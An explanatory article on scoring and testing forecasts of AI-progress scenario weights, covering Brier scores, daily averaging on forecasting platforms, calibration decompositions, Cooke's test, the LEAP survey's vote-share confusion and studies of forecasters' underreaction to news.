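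A publisher can calculate in January the extra penalty it should expect for ignoring a result due in the spring. If the several-week software project succeeds (42%), keeping the weights at 30/50/20 will add 0.058 to the expected penalty. If it doesn't (58%), keeping them instead of moving to 41/52/7 will add 0.030. The weighted average is 0.042. For a single scenario, this expected extra penalty is the variance of the revision, so it depends on how much the publisher expects to learn.

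All of this assumes that the new weights are right. If they are an overreaction, updating can produce a worse Brier score than keeping the old weights, because the score favours whichever forecast is closer to what the evidence supports.

A number can be stale for two reasons. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that under any strictly proper score, a forecaster's expected shortfall splits into an *information gap*, which comes from evidence she could have found but didn't, and a *reporting gap*, which comes from publishing a number other than the one her evidence supports. The publisher's 0.058 has an information gap if the staff never heard about the spring result, and a reporting gap if they read about it but are waiting until January to update. Readers lose the same amount either way, but more research would help only in the first case.

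Ye and colleagues used scores of this kind to train a language model. The model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome was known, and each forecast received its own Brier score. On new events from March to May 2026, the model's average score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one, and the model got better at both finding evidence and turning it into probabilities.

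### Scoring a forecast every day

A forecast that was good in January can be poor by July, so many forecasting projects score forecasts by the day. They carry each forecast forward until the forecaster replaces it, score the current one for each day against the eventual outcome, and average the daily scores. The Good Judgment Project averaged its Brier scores over days, questions and people. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes the same method for the project's public website.

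Metaculus averages log scores over time, and gives an example using its "Baseline" score, on which 0 is as good as a coin flip and 100 is perfect. A question stays open for five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day and scores 0. She forecasts 40% on the second day (−32) and 70% on the third (+49). She doesn't update on the fourth day, so the 70% still stands and scores +49 again. On the fifth day she forecasts 80% (+68). Her average over the five days is +27.

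Now take a question that stays open for 100 days. Two forecasters start at 20%. One stays there, and the other moves to 60% at the end of day 40. If the event happens, the mover's Brier score is

(40 × 0.8² + 60 × 0.4²) ÷ 100 = 0.352

| | Brier if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Log if it happens | Log if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 1.609 | 0.223 |
| Moves to 60% after day 40 | 0.352 | 0.232 | 0.950 | 0.639 |

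Suppose the evidence on day 40 supported a probability of 60%, and nothing relevant happened afterwards. The mover's expected Brier score is 0.304 and the stayer's is 0.400. The difference, 0.096, is the square of the stayer's 40-point error (0.16) multiplied by the 60% of days on which the stayer was out of date. But there is a 40% chance that the event won't happen, and then the mover's score is almost six times as bad as the stayer's, even though she was right to move.

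One question like this isn't enough to separate skill from luck, and a report with a single set of scenarios for 2030 gets only one outcome. It would take about 24 independent questions of this kind for the updating forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in an average.

Daily averaging also makes the penalty for waiting depend on the length of the delay. If the evidence moves to 14/48/38 at the end of June 2026 and the new edition appears in January 2027, the old weights are out of date for six of the forecast's 60 months and add only about 0.006 to the lifetime score. Keeping them to the end would add about 0.052, even if no further evidence arrived. Averaging does not help a finance ministry that sets its budget in September 2026, because the forecast it uses is out by the full 0.058. A scorer who cares about such readers could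 count some days more heavily, but has to choose them in advance.

### Scoring only the first or the last forecast

If a scorer looks only at day 1, both forecasters score 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. A first-forecast score can show how good a forecast was when it was published, but it doesn't reward revising or penalise failing to revise.

Scoring only the forecast on day 100 has the opposite problem, because it ignores how long a bad number stood. The mover gets 0.16 or 0.36, the same as if she had waited until day 99 to move. It also makes forecasters look better, because most questions get easier as they near their end. In one count, Metaculus' pooled forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.092 when the questions resolved, 0.112 a month earlier and 0.145 a year earlier. Far fewer questions had been open for a year (334 against 1,710), so part of the gap may come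 from differences between the questions. The choice of moment also affects which forecast looks worst. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the community's worst forecast at resolution was about whether the crypto exchange FTX would default, while its worst over all times was about a different crypto question.

A score at one moment is still useful if everyone forecasts at that moment. Metaculus calls this a "spot" score and normally uses the forecasts standing when the site first reveals the community's prediction. The publisher of an annual report could give both a spot score for publication day, which measures the weights as first published, and a daily average, which measures them over the whole forecast period. A large gap between the two would suggest that the weights went out of date, although a single surprising outcome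 could also produce one for a forecast that was kept up to date.

### Questions that can end early

Daily scoring can stop being proper if the number of days that count depends on the event being forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and related sites had this flaw.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that rapid progress arrives halfway to the deadline, a 10% chance that it arrives at the end, and an 80% chance that it doesn't arrive. The site averages scores only over the days on which the question was open. If rapid progress arrives halfway, the first-half forecast makes up the whole score; otherwise it makes up half. In that forecast, "yes" therefore counts for 0.10 + (0.10 ÷ 2) = 0.15 and "no" for 0.80 ÷ 2 = 0.40. The best number to enter is 0.15 ÷ 0.55, or 27%, although the forecaster believes the probability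 is 20%.

If nothing has happened by halfway, her honest probability and her best entry are both 11%. The site would record a fall from 27% to 11%, although her honest probability had fallen only from 20% to 11%. Anyone studying her revisions would overestimate how much she had changed her mind.

Metaculus avoids this by always dividing by the question's full scheduled length and entering zeros for the days after an early answer. Each day then counts equally whatever happens, and 20% is again the best entry. But people who correctly forecast an early event are often disappointed by their scores. The problem doesn't arise for scenarios that a panel judges only at the end of 2030, like those in Karger and colleagues' survey, because none of them can be settled early.

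### How the platforms treat old forecasts

Good Judgment Open carries a forecast forward every day until its owner submits a new one, and a forecast from the first week counts as much on day 100 as one made that morning. An out-of-date forecast is penalised only through its daily score. The site also shows each user the median score of everyone with an active forecast, including people who forecast once and never came back. An attentive forecaster may look good against that median partly because others have stopped updating. A forecaster could also create this advantage deliberately. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes one who creates puppet accounts and enters bad forecasts from them to improve her relative score. Because forecasts are carried forward, each puppet account has to forecast only once.

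Good Judgment Open doesn't count the days before a user's first forecast. Someone who waits until day 90, when the answer is nearly clear, and then correctly says 95% gets a Brier score of 0.0025, while the mover, who forecast from the start, gets 0.352. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) announced a change to discourage such waiting, which rewarded people for being right for as long as possible and gave last-minute forecasts very little effect. Under Metaculus' current rules, days without a forecast score zero, so a forecaster who thinks she can beat zero has reason to start as soon as she can.

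Metaculus also lets people withdraw a forecast, an option it presented as a way to avoid being "on the hook" for updates. After withdrawing, a forecaster keeps the score she has already earned but scores zero from then on, and her forecast no longer counts towards the community prediction. In an example from Metaculus, one of three forecasters withdraws her 60% forecast three days into a five-day question, and the community prediction falls from 60% to 50%.

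Being able to withdraw changes the incentives for a forecaster who has stopped paying attention. If the stayer remains at 20% after the evidence has moved to 60%, her expected score on the Baseline scale is about −52 for each remaining day. Withdrawing would give her 0 and updating an expected +3, so withdrawing is almost as good as updating and far better than leaving the old forecast in place.

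Metaculus' API documentation also lists an optional time at which a forecast is automatically withdrawn, and in June 2025 Metaculus announced changes to automatic withdrawal. While a forecast stands, its age does not affect its owner's score, but it does reduce the forecast's influence on the published community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

Users who still agree with an old number can "reaffirm" it, which records the same probability under a new date. A scoring formula would give the reaffirmed 20% and the forgotten 20% the same points every day.

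## What can a calibration test show about fixed weights?

A common way to check a forecaster's record is to ask whether the things she gave 20% happened about 20% of the time. If they did, and her other probabilities match the outcomes as closely, she is *calibrated*. The check needs only her stated probabilities and the outcomes, so anyone can run it on a published record. A forecaster can pass it without ever revising her probabilities.

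### Drawing the curve

A single forecast for 2030 is not enough to measure calibration. If the invented publisher instead announced, at the start of every quarter, the probability that AI progress in that quarter would be rapid, a reader could draw a *calibration curve* after enough quarters. She would group the forecasts by stated probability and plot each group's average against the share of its quarters in which progress was rapid. A point on the diagonal means that the two agree. If progress was rapid in 35% of the quarters with forecasts near 20%, that group's point lies above the diagonal, and the publisher's probabilities for those quarters were too low.

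Choosing the width of the groups takes judgement. With wide groups, 11% and 19% count as the same forecast. With very narrow ones, a group may hold a single forecast. The share that came true in such a group is always 0% or 100%, so even an excellent forecaster looks badly calibrated. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* recommends other ways of estimating the curve when there are nearly as many groups as forecasts.

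A publisher that keeps its weight on rapid progress at 20% has only one group of forecasts, so its calibration curve is a single point. That point lies on the diagonal if progress is rapid in a fifth of all quarters, whichever quarters those are.

### Murphy's three parts

A forecaster can get a bad Brier score because her numbers are off, because she can't tell likely cases from unlikely ones, or because the events were hard for anyone to predict. Allan Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, gave each of these its own term:

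Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster states the probability Pₖ on nₖ of her N occasions. The event happens on a share fₖ of those occasions, and on a share f of all N. Then

calibration error = Σ (nₖ ÷ N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²

discrimination = Σ (nₖ ÷ N)(fₖ − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Calibration error, which Murphy calls "reliability", is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal. Discrimination, which he calls "resolution", is how widely the points spread around the overall frequency, and more of it improves the score by lowering it. Uncertainty depends only on the events. A forecaster who always says 5% about an event that happens 5% of the time scores 0.0475. That looks far better than the 0.16 scored by someone who always says 20% about an event that happens 20% of the time, but the first forecaster has shown no more skill than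 the second.

Siegert reaches the same three terms with almost no algebra. Siegert first replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group, and the resulting improvement in the Brier score is the calibration error. Replacing every forecast with the overall frequency gives a score equal to the uncertainty, and the amount by which the corrected forecasts improve on that score is the discrimination. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general split this way.

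### A constant 20% can pass

Now suppose the quarters come in two kinds. In half of them the AI companies have just opened large new data centres, and the chance of rapid progress is 35%. In the other half they haven't, and the chance is 5%. Progress is therefore rapid in 20% of quarters overall. Four publishers treat this evidence differently:

| Publisher | Forecast without / with new data centres | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
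|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revises | 20% / 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Revises halfway | 12.5% / 27.5% | 0.0056 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1431 |
| Revises fully | 5% / 35% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1375 |
| Overreacts | 0% / 50% | 0.0125 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The publisher that never revises is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score of the four. A ranking by calibration alone would tie it for first with the publisher that revises fully, ahead of two publishers whose forecasts were more useful. Its weight is off by 15 percentage points in every quarter, and the square of that error, 0.0225, is the expected penalty for an out-of-date weight from the previous section. Murphy's split counts that penalty as missing discrimination, so a calibration test can't detect it.

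A publisher can show zero discrimination without having neglected any evidence, however. If nobody could have known about the data centres in advance, 20% was the best available forecast and the publisher was right to leave it alone. A reader can check for neglect by sorting the quarters by the evidence instead of by the stated probability. In this example, the forecast event occurred in 35% of quarters after data centres opened and 5% of other quarters, while the publisher gave 20% for both. She has to choose the evidence before looking at the outcomes, because anyone who tries enough ways of sorting past quarters will find a pattern by luck.

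Other fixed weights fail the test. A publisher that says 30% in every quarter has a calibration error of 0.01, because its number was wrong from the start. Suppose all the quarters without new data centres come first, and a publisher correctly starts at 5% but never changes its forecast. The observed frequency over the full record is 20%, so its calibration error is 0.0225. A reader couldn't tell from the overall curve that this weight was once right. She would have to plot the early and late quarters separately. The early point would then lie on the diagonal, and the late point would lie far above it.

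Measured discrimination also depends on what the forecasts are compared with. Murphy's formula compares the forecaster with someone who always states the overall frequency, and Siegert argues that this baseline is often too easy to beat when the data have a trend. He tested forecasts of average European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, a period of visible warming. The forecasts beat the long-run average by 0.079 degrees on a ranked score like the one described earlier, but they beat a simple rule that predicted each summer from the one before by only 0.043 degrees. AI capabilities have a much steeper trend, so a forecaster who beats a constant may only have noticed that AI keeps improving.

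### Should discrimination make up for bad calibration?

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, object to relying on the Brier score because it can favor a badly calibrated expert over a perfectly calibrated one. They imagine two experts who forecast rain on 1,000 days, each saying 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first expert, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days in every group below 50% and 99% of the days in every group above. It almost never rains when the second expert says 45%, yet her Brier score is about half the first expert's (0.09 against 0.17 on the scale used here, where lower is better). Cooke concludes elsewhere that anyone who bases decisions on the second expert's forecasts will regret it.

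The example doesn't support that conclusion. People who carry an umbrella whenever the forecast is above some threshold will carry it on the same number of days whichever expert they follow, but those who follow the second expert get caught in the rain less often, whatever the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, they get caught on 5 days instead of 125. The second expert's error is also easy to correct, since a reader who has seen her record can read "45%" as 1%. Relabelling a constant 20% only produces another constant, so readers can't correct it in the same way.

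Nane and Cooke have a more convincing example. Someone gives heads a 50% chance before each of 100 coin tosses, and all 100 come up heads. Her average Brier score is 0.25, the same as if she had seen 50 heads and 50 tails, but a calibration test would reject her forecasts. Judging a fixed weight therefore requires both the score and the test.

### Cooke's test, step by step

A calibration curve is never perfectly straight, so a reader has to decide how much of the deviation is luck. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, a method for weighting experts by their past performance, contains a formal test for this. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes it for experts who estimate quantities:

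1. Each expert answers a set of questions, typically ten, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity she gives five values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.
2. These values mark off six intervals. If she is calibrated, the truth should fall in them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05).
3. The analyst counts the share s of true values that fell in each interval.
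4. He computes 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ), where N is the number of questions. This is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge.
5. He looks up how often a calibrated expert would get a result at least this large, using the chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom. That probability is her *statistical accuracy* score. Near 1 is good, and near 0 means that luck is an unlikely explanation.

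Suppose that for ten questions the counts in the six intervals are 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2. Four true values fell outside the expert's 90% range, instead of the expected one. The formula gives 6.98 and a score of 0.22, so by this test the result is not very unusual, even though the expert was plainly overconfident. With the same proportions over 40 questions, the score would be 0.00004. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise that avoids tiring them. Such differences are common. Across the 6,761 expert forecasts that Nane and Cooke analysed, the truth fell at the extremes of the experts' ranges far too often.

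The same formula works for a weight on rapid progress, with two possible outcomes instead of six intervals. Suppose a publisher keeps the weight at 20% for 20 quarters and progress is rapid in four of them. The predicted and actual shares match exactly, so the formula gives zero and the publisher gets the top score of 1. Because the calculation doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes, the publisher would get the same score if the four rapid quarters were the last four, though a reader would then want to know why the weight hadn't moved.

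In Cooke's model, an expert's weight is her accuracy score multiplied by an *information* score, which is higher the more narrowly she concentrates her probability. If her accuracy is below a cut-off, she gets no weight. Accuracy affects the weights more than information does, because it varies between experts by several orders of magnitude, while information usually varies by less than a factor of three. Cooke also does not want the test to reward learning. An expert who saw that the true values fell outside her first few ranges might widen the rest, and Cooke assumes that she doesn't.

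### How many outcomes does it take?

Suppose one forecaster gave rapid progress by the end of 2030 a weight of 20% and another gave it 40%. If it happens, the evidence favours the 40% forecast by 2 to 1, so a reader who started out evenly split between the two should now give a 67% probability to the 40% forecast being the better one. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the 20% forecast by 0.8 to 0.6, or 4 to 3, and the same reader should give only a 57% probability to the 20% forecast being better.

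If the true chance is 40%, each outcome gives, on average, less than half a deciban of evidence against an estimate of 20%, which is too little for people to notice.

A reader can work out how many outcomes she would need. Say she wants to reject 20% wrongly no more than 5% of the time (*5% significance*) and to reject it correctly 80% of the time if the truth is 40% (*80% power*). The normal approximation gives

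n = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.842 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)]² = [(0.658 + 0.412) ÷ 0.2]² ≈ 29

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Because outcomes come in whole numbers, an exact calculation raises the answer to 35, and she rejects 20% if at least 12 of the 35 events happen. So she needs roughly 30 independent cases, which would take about 150 years for a publisher that forecasts one five-year period after another.

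Doubling a probability is a large revision. Most disagreements over scenario weights are about smaller differences, which would take more cases to detect. Telling 20% from 30% would take about 110 cases, and telling 20% from 25% would take about 420.

When there are few cases, passing a calibration test is only weak evidence that a weight is right. Suppose a publisher gives each of ten events a 20% chance, and the true chance of each is 40%. The reader can reject 20% only if five or more of the events happen, which has a 37% chance. So a weight that is half the true chance would pass the test 63% of the time.

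Finding out whether a publisher ignored useful evidence by keeping a weight fixed takes even longer. In the data centre example, the publisher that revises fully leads by an average of 0.0225 a quarter, but the difference in any one quarter varies by about 0.11 by chance. It would take 98 quarters, more than 24 years, for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

### A hundred questions about one thing

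Asking more questions helps less if the same pace of progress drives all the outcomes. A survey could include a hundred AI milestones that all resolve within a year, but they would tend to come true or fail together.

Suppose each of 100 milestones has a 5% chance of happening in a slow year and a 35% chance in a fast one, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A forecaster who can't tell which is coming gives every milestone 20%, and is perfectly calibrated over the long run. In any one year, though, about 5 or about 35 milestones will happen, and hardly ever 20. If the milestones were independent, the typical error would be 4, so a test that assumes independence would reject her forecasts almost every year. Someone who gave every milestone 35% before a fast year would appear very well calibrated.

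Statisticians correct for this with the correlation ρ between any two questions. The number of independent cases that n questions are worth, when the aim is to estimate how often such events happen, is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is 0.0225 ÷ 0.16 = 0.14, the share of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the kind of year. The 100 questions give as much information as 100 ÷ 14.9, or about 7, independent cases. Adding more questions for the same year cannot raise this number above 7.1. Reaching 30 independent cases would take about five such years, and more if fast years tend to follow fast years.

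Real AI surveys also contain questions whose outcomes are likely to be correlated. About half of the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concerned benchmarks related to AI research and development, where one strong model can raise several scores at once. Many questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) ask for forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress, to estimate how much risk rapid progress would add. The correlation between real questions is hard to know in advance, so 0.14 is only an illustration. At a higher correlation of 0.3, a hundred questions would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

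Adding forecasters doesn't help either. In a study of ice sheets that Nane and Cooke reanalysed, 20 experts each estimated 16 quantities, which makes 320 forecasts but only 16 outcomes. Differences between the quantities explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' ranges, while differences between the experts explained less than 2%. When one expert did badly on a question, the others usually did too.

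Forecasts made for a given scenario are easier to test than the weights on the scenarios. If a fast year arrives, all 100 of the "35% if the year is fast" forecasts can be tested, and they count as 100 independent cases if the pace of progress was the only thing the milestones shared. The same year provides only one case for testing the forecaster's 50% chance of a fast year. Researchers might therefore learn fairly soon whether the forecasts of AI's effects in a report like Karger and colleagues' survey of economists were any good, but wait decades to learn the same about the report's weights.

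### A survey that asked for votes and reported probabilities

All these tests assume that the published number is a probability and that the event it refers to will clearly either happen or not. One of the best-known sets of AI scenario weights met neither condition when it first appeared.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its first round, in the summer of 2025, gave AI experts the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 described at the start of this article. Connacher Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the average expert put the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario at 23%, and the slow one at 28%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the 23% as the experts' odds of rapid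 progress.

The survey instead asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute will settle the question by asking the panel, or a similar group of experts, to choose in December 2030. Each answer is therefore a predicted share of votes. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared it to an election forecast. A model that predicts a candidate will win 55% of the vote may give the candidate a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, someone asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted might answer 100% even if they think an eruption is only slightly more likely than not, since the volcanologists will surely agree about it.

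titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. In an example close to titotal's, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to do so even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

(0.23 × 85) + (0.77 × 20) = 35%

Her 23% is not the best answer under either squared or absolute error. According to titotal, the institute scores these answers by squared error, which makes 35% her best answer. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

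Working backwards is just as treacherous, because the same answer fits very different beliefs:

| Expected vote for "rapid" if it happens | Expected vote for "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 95% | 10% | 15% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |

An expert can report her probability as her vote share only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right. There is good reason to expect a split vote. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was already close to artificial general intelligence, and complained that it set too high a floor for the other two. Connacher Murphy replied that some people held the opposite view, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who disagree this much about what a description means will not all choose the same scenario in 2030, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

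It is also unclear which question the experts answered. The wording about panelists comes before several pages of scenario descriptions. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted answering as if the survey had asked for a probability. If most of the others did the same, the original report was closer to their beliefs than the corrected one, but nobody can tell from the answers whether they did.

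The institute first agreed to say that the figures concerned the "best matching" scenario, but defended presenting them as probabilities. By 2 December 2025 it had gone further, changing the wording but not the numbers. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and the announcement adds that 28% will choose the slow one.

Its researchers asked about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and without an agreed way to settle the matter, no one could score the forecasts or reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of a stubborn expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking him what his colleagues will say is still useful. Karger also pointed out that the report has five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that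 most of the report holds despite the error.

These reasons justify using a panel as the judge, but they don't require asking for vote shares. The institute could have asked for the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, as titotal suggested. In the spring of 2026, it asked a similar question about the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). That event will either happen or not, so the 80% is a probability rather than a vote share, although it still concerns the panel's opinion.

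A score on the 2025 question will show how well people predicted a vote. Say the panel in 2030 splits 10% for slow, 30% for moderate and 60% for rapid. The average expert's forecast was 28%, 49% and 23%, so the sum of the squared errors is

(0.28 − 0.10)² + (0.49 − 0.30)² + (0.23 − 0.60)² = 0.032 + 0.036 + 0.137 = 0.205

A poor result could mean that the experts underestimated AI's progress, that they foresaw it but misjudged how their colleagues would read the descriptions, or that the panel's membership had changed. Calibration doesn't apply to the answer, because 23% is a predicted share of the vote rather than a probability. If the experts had given a range for the share, as in Cooke's method, a tester could at least check whether the vote fell inside it.

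The mix-up can mislead anyone tracking how the weights have moved. LEAP asked for a predicted vote share, while Karger and colleagues' later survey asked for the probability that a panel would judge the scenario the best match. The difference between LEAP's 23% for the rapid scenario and the 16% given by AI experts in the later survey therefore doesn't by itself show that experts became more sceptical within months. Someone who puts the probability at 16%, and expects "rapid" to get 80% of the votes if it wins and 12% if it loses, should predict a vote share of 23%, so she could give both answers without changing her mind.

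## Do forecasters in general revise too little, and does revising more often help?

A sound forecaster can't predict her own next revision (the martingale property), so a reader can test a series of published forecasts by looking for predictable patterns in the revisions. This test sometimes works before the outcome is known, whereas a calibration test has to wait for outcomes. Economists have tested forecasts of inflation and oil prices this way since the 1980s, and more recent studies have tested probabilities from forecasting tournaments.

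### What partial updating looks like

Suppose new evidence warrants raising the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, and nothing relevant happens afterwards. A publisher that closes half the remaining gap in each edition would publish 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%. Its revisions of 10, 5 and 2.5 points halve each time, so a reader who knew the publisher's habit could predict the rest after seeing the first.

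To put this generally, let qₜ be the probability that the evidence supports at edition t, and let λ be the share of its old number that the publisher keeps (here 0.5). It prints

pₜ = λpₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)qₜ

Subtracting the same equation for the previous edition gives

pₜ − pₜ₋₁ = λ(pₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₂) + (1 − λ)(qₜ − qₜ₋₁)

The last term is news, which nobody could have predicted, so on average each revision is λ times the one before. Rearranging the first equation gives the distance still to go:

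qₜ − pₜ = [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] × (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)

When λ is 0.5, the remaining gap equals the revision just made. For example, a publisher that has just moved 10 points to 30% still has 10 points left to move. A publisher that updates fully has a λ of zero, and both patterns disappear.

### Does one revision predict the next?

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested for the first of these patterns. He called a forecast weakly efficient if past revisions predict neither later revisions nor the final error. The simplest version of the test is a regression on successive revisions of a forecast for the same target:

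revisionₜ = a + b × revisionₜ₋₁ + error

An efficient forecaster has a b of zero, and the partial updater above has a b of λ. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. The tests may not have been independent, since one oil shock can move many forecasts at once, but chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided count.

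An earlier paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984), found that forecasters were slow to incorporate news. They may have been avoiding large, rapid changes that could make them look inconsistent. If so, they knew more than they published, and more research would not have made them revise faster.

Scott Alexander suspected that Metaculus forecasts drift, which led to a similar test. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* checked whether each day's change in the community prediction was correlated with the previous day's, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Overall the correlation was negative, meaning that a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next.

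The author attributes this to noise. If the right number stays at 20% but a few erratic predictions push the median to 23%, the median will probably fall back the next day. Questions with more predictions should be less noisy, and they did show less of this reversal. For the questions with the most predictions, the correlation between one day's change and the next day's was roughly 0.1, so a 1-point rise one day predicted a further rise of about 0.1 points the next. Over two days the effect vanished or reversed slightly. The author was not fully convinced that this momentum was real.

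The result is evidence against the idea that the site's forecasts lag by a predictable few days. It is weaker evidence about slower drifts. A forecast that takes three months to move 10 points moves about 0.1 points a day on average, which the noise could easily obscure.

### Do revisions predict errors?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2015, tested for the other pattern. They compared the final error of a group's average forecast with the last revision to it:

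outcome − forecast = c + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + error

Both forecasts are for the same future period. If β is positive, the average forecast moved in the right direction but not far enough, and λ is β ÷ (1 + β).

For inflation forecasts by US professional forecasters from 1969 to 2010, β was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by 1 point, inflation was on average 1.23 points higher than the new forecast. This makes λ about 0.55, so the average forecast moved only 45% of the way to the level the evidence supported. A scenario probability revised by the same fraction would rise from 20% to 29% when the evidence supported 40%. Pooled forecasts of five economic variables in twelve industrialised countries gave almost the same β.

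The stickiness fell after a few quarters of recession and largely disappeared just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when every forecaster could see that something important had happened. In the United States it reached a low around 1983–84, after a decade of economic turbulence, and rose again in the calmer years that followed.

A lagging average doesn't prove that any one forecaster reasons badly. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that three quite different stories produce the same equation:

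- **Some people aren't looking.** In each period only some forecasters take in the news, and they update fully. A λ of 0.55 would mean that each forecaster does so every six to seven months on average.
- **Everyone sees a blurred picture.** Each forecaster gets a noisy signal and rightly gives it less than full weight. Averaging removes most of the noise, but the caution remains, so the group moves too little even though each member is doing the best she can.
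- **Changing your mind is embarrassing.** If a forecaster minimises her expected squared error plus a penalty of α times her squared revision, she stops when the remaining expected error is α times the revision. In that case β measures her concern for her reputation.

They doubt that reputation explains most of it, because consumers' expectations and those implied by financial markets showed similar patterns. The theory also requires that no other public information predict the errors after accounting for revisions. They found that past inflation, interest rates and oil prices did not, but unemployment did.

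*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to individual professional forecasters. It found that individuals typically overreacted to news, even though their average forecast underreacted.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Evidence warrants a move from 20% to 40%, but only four forecasters in ten notice it, and they all jump to 50%. The average is now

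(0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 20) = 32%

The four forecasters who noticed the evidence all revised too far, but the average is still 8 points short because the other six missed it. Advice to react more strongly would be wrong for those four and wouldn't help the rest. The weights in surveys such as Karger and colleagues' are also group averages, so they could lag in the same way.

Correcting for the lag may not improve accuracy much either. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite an estimate that adjusting average forecasts by their latest revision would have reduced their mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

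### Does total movement match the fall in uncertainty?

Tests on pairs of revisions can miss a forecaster who underreacts once and never catches up. Augenblick and Rabin developed a test that uses the whole series. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared revisions and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the two must match on average:

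expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

People should change their minds only as much as they learn. The proof follows from the martingale property. For a single revision from p to p′,

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

Given today's p, the expected value of p − p′ is zero, so the right-hand side is zero on average. In the earlier software-project example, the 20% probability of rapid progress could move to 38.1% or 6.9%. Expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.024.

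No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so total movement, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should average p(1 − p), where p is the first published probability. For a probability that starts at 20%, this is 0.16.

Suppose news arrives that is equally likely to raise the warranted weight from 20% to 40% or lower it to zero. The table shows how four publishers would do on the test.

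| Publisher | Weights printed after good news | Average movement up to the outcome | Ratio to 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises fully | 40% | 0.160 | 1.00 |
| Closes half the gap, three times | 30%, 35%, 37.5% | 0.134 | 0.84 |
| Overreacts to good news | 60% | 0.240 | 1.50 |
| Never revises | 20% | 0.160 | 1.00 |

The test detects the partial updater and the one that overreacts. It passes the publisher that ignored the news altogether.

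### Why a weight that never moves escapes

A publisher that holds 20% until the outcome makes one move, at the very end. If the weight is calibrated, the expected size of that move is

(0.20 × 0.8²) + (0.80 × 0.2²) = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16

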